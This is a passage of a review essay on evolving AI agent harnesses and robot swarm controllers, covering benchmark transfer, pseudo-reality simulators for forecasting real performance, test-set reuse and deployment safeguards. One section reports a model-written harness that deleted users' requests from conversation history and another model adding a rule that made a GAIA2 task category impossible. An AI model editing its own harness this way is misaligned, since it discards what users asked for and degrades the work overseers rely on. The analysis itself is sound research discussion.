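| APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

Of the average gain of 12.5 points, 11.2 come from BrowseComp-Plus, in which the agent searches a large collection of documents. A broad search could print millions of characters, and the original harness passed all of them to the model. This exceeded the model's input limit and ended 65 tasks. The evolved harness shortens long outputs, and the model answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly with it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

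The shortened outputs did transfer, because the harness acquired this feature on other tasks. But they removed a basic fault that engineers had already avoided in Codex. The results suggest that an evolved harness transfers well when a new task exposes the same fault as the old ones, and makes little difference otherwise. SWE-bench Verified is also not entirely new, since it consists of software repairs, like one of the training benchmarks. Xu ran these tests with only one model and one evolved harness.

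Evolution can also make a harness worse. To save space, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, wrote code that deleted old parts of a conversation, including users' requests. Without this information the model repeated its work, and it responded by cutting the saved history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its final harness scored 9 points lower than the original on the training benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol made a smaller mistake when Xu continued its evolution on Claw-Eval. It added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, an earlier training benchmark, impossible to complete, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Xu had mixed some old tasks into the later rounds to prevent such losses, but none in the final round came from that category.

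Zhang and colleagues also took a harness that had evolved on Terminal-Bench, another set of terminal tasks, and ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. The transfer appears to have added only a few points, because they report an average gain of about 17 points over SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks, and those three account for nearly all of it.

### What a population adds

DarwinX is the only one of these three harness projects that uses a population, but its results do not show that it needed one. On the web tasks, where it gained most, the system rejected every merged harness, and the gains came from a short series of edits along one main line. The archive may still have helped by letting the search go back to earlier versions. Xu suggests keeping several versions in future because the models all tended to make the same few kinds of edit.

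The controller studies don't settle the question either. Usaratniwart and colleagues evolved rewards and Ogbodo and colleagues evolved levels, but both groups trained their agents with PPO. COvolve compared a mixture of evolved agents with the latest one, but its unseen mazes were too easy to show a difference between them.

A better experiment would start several search methods from the same harness and the same fixed model. One method would revise a single harness, another would select among a population, and a third would make random edits and keep the best result. Each would get the same number of trial runs, and the unevolved harness would get equivalent extra time to retry the test tasks. The harnesses would evolve on several families of tasks. A separate team would then choose the tests so that the developers could not prepare for them. The tests would include new tasks from the same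 families, tasks from new families that need familiar skills, and tasks that need a skill no training task had used.

If Lehman and colleagues are right about diversity, the population's advantage should grow as the tests become less familiar. If robustness depends on breadth of training instead, the methods should decline at about the same rate. The researchers would have to repeat each search several times, because a single run may do well by luck, and use far more than 41 test tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 61% to 68%, they would need roughly 700 tasks per harness if each harness faced different tasks, and fewer if all faced the same ones.

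For robot controllers, researchers would run the experiment with the same simulator, network and amount of computation for evolution and gradient training. They would raise one parameter beyond its range, then several together, and finally add a change the simulator had never included, such as a missing leg. They could also train a specialist controller for each test condition to estimate the best achievable score, so that an impossible condition would not count against either method.

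## Whether transfer can be judged before deployment

Designers need to know whether a finished controller will work in the real world before they deploy it. If a quick test could predict this, evolution could select for transfer just as it selects for speed. Without such a test, only real use will filter out the bad agents. Ligot (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that swarm robotics lacked a reliable procedure for predicting real-world performance.

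Many researchers test in more simulated environments. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tests trained swarms in environments with new layouts, without retraining them, and recommends simulation because such tests need many robots and many settings. These tests show how a swarm copes with a new layout, but if the same physics engine runs the old and new environments, a controller can keep exploiting that engine's errors.

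### A second simulator as a stand-in

A pseudo-reality is a simulator that takes the place of the real world in a test. The procedure has four steps.

1. Designers evolve controllers in simulator A and choose among them by their scores in A alone.
2. They make simulator B by changing something in A, such as the amount of sensor noise.
3. They run the finished controllers in B without evolving them any further.
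4. They use the score in B as a forecast of the real score, and the drop from A to B as a sign of how fragile the controller is.

*Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* used this procedure to compare design methods for 20 e-pucks. Each method produced ten controllers, and each controller ran ten times in A and ten times in B.

A controller that exploits a quirk of simulator A will probably do worse wherever that quirk is missing, whether in simulator B or on a real floor, so B can reveal the problem without being more realistic than A.

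Ligot and Birattari first tried the idea in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*. In earlier work on foraging and gathering, EvoStick's neural networks had beaten Vanilla's state machines in simulation but lost to them on real robots. Ligot and Birattari looked for a simulator B that would reproduce this reversal, and stopped at the first one that did. It had three times as much wheel noise as simulator A. Noise in the light sensors, which read from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.90, and the chance of failing to locate a neighbour rose from 85% to 90%. EvoStick's foraging networks did significantly worse in B than in A.

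In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari had picked B because it gave this result, so they added a second experiment with many simulators drawn at random from a range around A, and performance dropped again.

All the simulators use the same equations and differ only in five noise settings, so complexity can't explain these drops, although researchers often blame the reality gap on the real world being more complex than any simulator. Extra noise might explain some of the drops, since about 97% of the random simulators would have had noisier light sensors than A.

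A later experiment makes it unlikely that B is simply closer to reality. Ligot and Birattari designed 40 controllers in A and 40 in B, then ran them all on real e-pucks. On the robots, EvoStick's networks lost 81% of their simulated performance when designed in A and 86% when designed in B. Chocolate's state machines lost 29% and 25%. Designing in B gave no better results on the robots, which fits the Brussels group's view that controllers overfit whichever simulator they were designed in.

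### How accurate the forecasts are

To find out whether pseudo-realities can forecast real scores, Ligot and Birattari used the 1,021 swarm controllers whose rankings appeared earlier. These came from 18 design methods and 45 missions. If θ is a controller's real score and θ̂ the forecast, the error is

error = ((θ̂ − θ)/θ)².

An error of 0.26 means that the forecast was wrong by √0.26, or about 51% of the real score. The table gives median errors.

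| Controllers | Simulator A | Hand-picked B | One random simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Evolved neural networks | almost 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Built from modules | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Designed by people | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The pseudo-realities were much more accurate overall, and nearly all of the improvement came from the evolved networks. For these networks, an error of 26 means the forecast was about six times the real score. Forecasting a score of zero for every controller would give an error of 1. Even the hand-picked simulator did no better than that for evolved networks, although its forecasts could still help to rank them.

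Some of the error comes from the real tests, because most controllers ran only once on the robots. Even a perfect forecast of a controller's average score would often have differed from the measured score. Chance in the simulated runs also adds error. Taking the median of 50 random simulators reduced the overall error from 0.41 to 0.295, but using more than ten made no significant further difference.

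Evolution depends more on rankings than on exact scores. Across all pairs of controllers, B identified the one that performed better in reality 54% of the time, compared with 51% for a random simulator and 47% for A. When the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a state machine, B was right in 67% of pairs and A in 51%. This could help designers choose a method. Simulated scores were misleading for this kind of comparison when Hasselmann and colleagues compared their nine types of evolved network.

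When both controllers came from the same family, each of the three forecasts was right only 45 to 46% of the time. An evolutionary algorithm compares networks with other networks, both from the same family, in every generation, so these results give little reason to think that selecting by score in B would improve transfer. Forecasting may be easier early in a run, when candidates differ more, but the data cover only finished controllers.

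### How a test set gets used up

A pseudo-reality gives a fair forecast only if it has no influence on which controllers the designers keep. Suppose a fragile controller has a 5% chance of passing the test in B by luck. A team that tests one fragile controller has a 5% chance of being misled. If the team keeps revising its method and tests 20 fragile controllers, the chance that at least one passes is

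1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and the team will keep the one that passes. The test set is then spent, because B has become part of the selection process and a high score in B is no longer independent evidence.

Ligot and Birattari's first pseudo-reality had a similar problem. They had tuned it to match certain robot results, so its agreement with those results could not show that it would predict others. They acknowledged this and then tested it on a much wider set of controllers. They also suggest using pseudo-realities to stop evolution early or to discard fragile candidates. Either could be useful, but a pseudo-reality used this way could no longer serve as an independent test of the resulting controllers. The disparity model that Koos and colleagues fitted during evolution also guides the search, so its predictions can't serve as the final test.

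Designers can keep a test set unseen by dividing their simulators at the start. They use some freely during development, and someone outside the team keeps the rest and runs the final controller on them once. If the designers change the controller after seeing the result, they need a new test set.

New simulators are easy to draw at random, but designers can still overfit the range they are drawn from. For instance, all of Ligot and Birattari's simulators add noise to each sensor independently, but Meeden found that the readings of real sensors can rise and fall together. A controller that fails under noise that affects several sensors together could therefore pass in any number of simulators drawn from this range.

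### Predicting generality from source code

It might also be possible to judge a program without running it. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict the generality of their Core War warriors this way, where generality is the share of 317 human-written programs that a warrior beat or tied. Measuring it directly takes a simulation of up to 80,000 steps against each opponent, and small changes to the code can reverse the result.

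They used a language model to turn each warrior's source code into a list of numbers, then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the generality scores. If yᵢ is a warrior's true generality, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

On test warriors, the method reached an R² of 0.461 with the larger of two language models and 0.442 with the smaller, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is what always predicting the average would score.

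The method therefore left 54% of the variance in generality unexplained. If generality had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the scores and predictions followed bell curves, the method would rank about 74% of pairs of candidates correctly. That would be accurate enough to discard weak candidates before simulating the rest, one of the uses Kumar and colleagues propose.

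The result doesn't show which features of the code make a warrior general. It may also overstate the predictor's accuracy, because later warriors often descend from earlier ones and the paper doesn't report whether close relatives of the training warriors were kept out of the test set. A search that selected for predicted generality would tend to find code whose generality the predictor overestimates, so the predictions would need regular checks against real battles. Core War has no reality gap, so the experiment is not evidence that source code can predict how a robot will behave outside simulation.

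### What successful trials can show

Trials in the real world avoid the simulator's errors, but it takes a surprising number of them to rule out rare failures. If a controller fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

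| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds in all 30 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 10%. Jakobi's T-maze network turned the correct way in all 60 runs, but its true failure rate could be almost 5%.

The 9.5% limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose 5% of a robot's work is on wet floors and all 30 trials were on dry ones. The robot might fail every time on a wet floor, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 5% + 0.95 × 9.5% ≈ 14%.

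Trials of identical copies may not be independent either. If the copies run in the same building on the same day, one problem may affect them all. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, n trials provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 30 trials are equivalent to about eight, and eight successes in eight trials are still consistent with a failure rate of about 31%.

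Correlation also makes spare robots less useful. Suppose each of two robots fails on 1% of missions, and a mission is lost only if both fail. The chance of losing it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If a robot and its spare each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, about 1 in 900 if their correlation is 0.1, and 1 in 100 if the robots always fail together. Giving the spare a different controller could reduce the correlation, but two controllers that evolved in the same simulator may still rely on the same simulator error.

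### Events that no test contains

Lehman and colleagues' argument about Knightian uncertainty applies to testing as well as training. A pseudo-reality with five noise settings will never produce a cable that wraps around a leg, and real trials will probably miss anything that happens once in ten years. An agent that passes every test therefore still has an unknown risk of failing after deployment.

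Ligot and Birattari suggest that a controller that does well in several simulators is in some sense intrinsically robust, and so more likely to cope with the real world. Their forecasts support this to some extent, since B's were more accurate than A's even though B was no better for designing controllers. But the real-world tests were in laboratory arenas, where the robots faced an ordinary reality gap, not the kind of event that worries Lehman and colleagues.

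Designers can also try to limit the damage from events they can't predict. One way is a staged release, in which a few robots start work under supervision and more join only if these do well. Suppose a hidden fault stops each robot on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Ten robots working for 30 days have a 26% chance of revealing it. If a hundred then work for another 30 days, they have a 95% chance, and about three failures would be expected. If 10,000 robots started work at once, about ten would fail every day.

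Deploying robots in small stages also limits the damage if they all fail in the same way, because only the robots already at work can fail. But a summer trial won't reveal a problem with ice, and a single mistake may do too much harm even in a small group.

Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs while the robot works. A simple detector stores typical sensor readings and measures how far each new reading is from the nearest stored one. If the distance is above a threshold, the robot switches to a cautious behaviour or calls for help. The threshold is hard to set. If the robot takes ten readings a second and 1% of normal readings exceed the threshold, it will raise 360 false alarms an hour, but with a higher threshold the detector will miss more of the situations that matter. The stored readings should include some from real robots, because the reality gap can make ordinary real readings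 look unfamiliar.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue for a similar check before deployment, in which simulators give a confidence estimate with each predicted score so that designers can avoid behaviours that the simulator models badly. Both kinds of check can miss problems, because a simulator can give high confidence to a wrong score and a detector can't pick up a change that leaves the sensor readings normal.

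### Data that would settle the question

The most direct experiment would compare two versions of evolution, each given the same number of simulations and real trials. One would select controllers only by their score in the design simulator, and the other would also use a prediction of how well each controller would transfer. If the second version repeatedly produced controllers that worked better on real robots, that would show that evolution can select for transfer.

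Researchers would also need to make forecasts before the real tests, for several types of robot and simulator. They should save controllers from throughout each evolutionary run and test each one many times, to separate poor forecasts from luck. They would need about 1,200 independent pairs of controllers, or 2,400 controllers, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ranking accuracy of 54% from guessing. Ligot and Birattari had 43,520 pairs, but these reused the same 1,021 controllers and so were far from independent.

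For unmodelled events, the most useful data would be records of failures after deployment, including the controller's earlier test results, the cause of the failure, and whether a detector raised an alarm in time. The records would also have to cover robots that worked without trouble, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the robots that failed had done worse in testing. If most serious failures involved controllers that had passed every test and done as well as the others, the case for relying on staged release and filtering during use would be much stronger.
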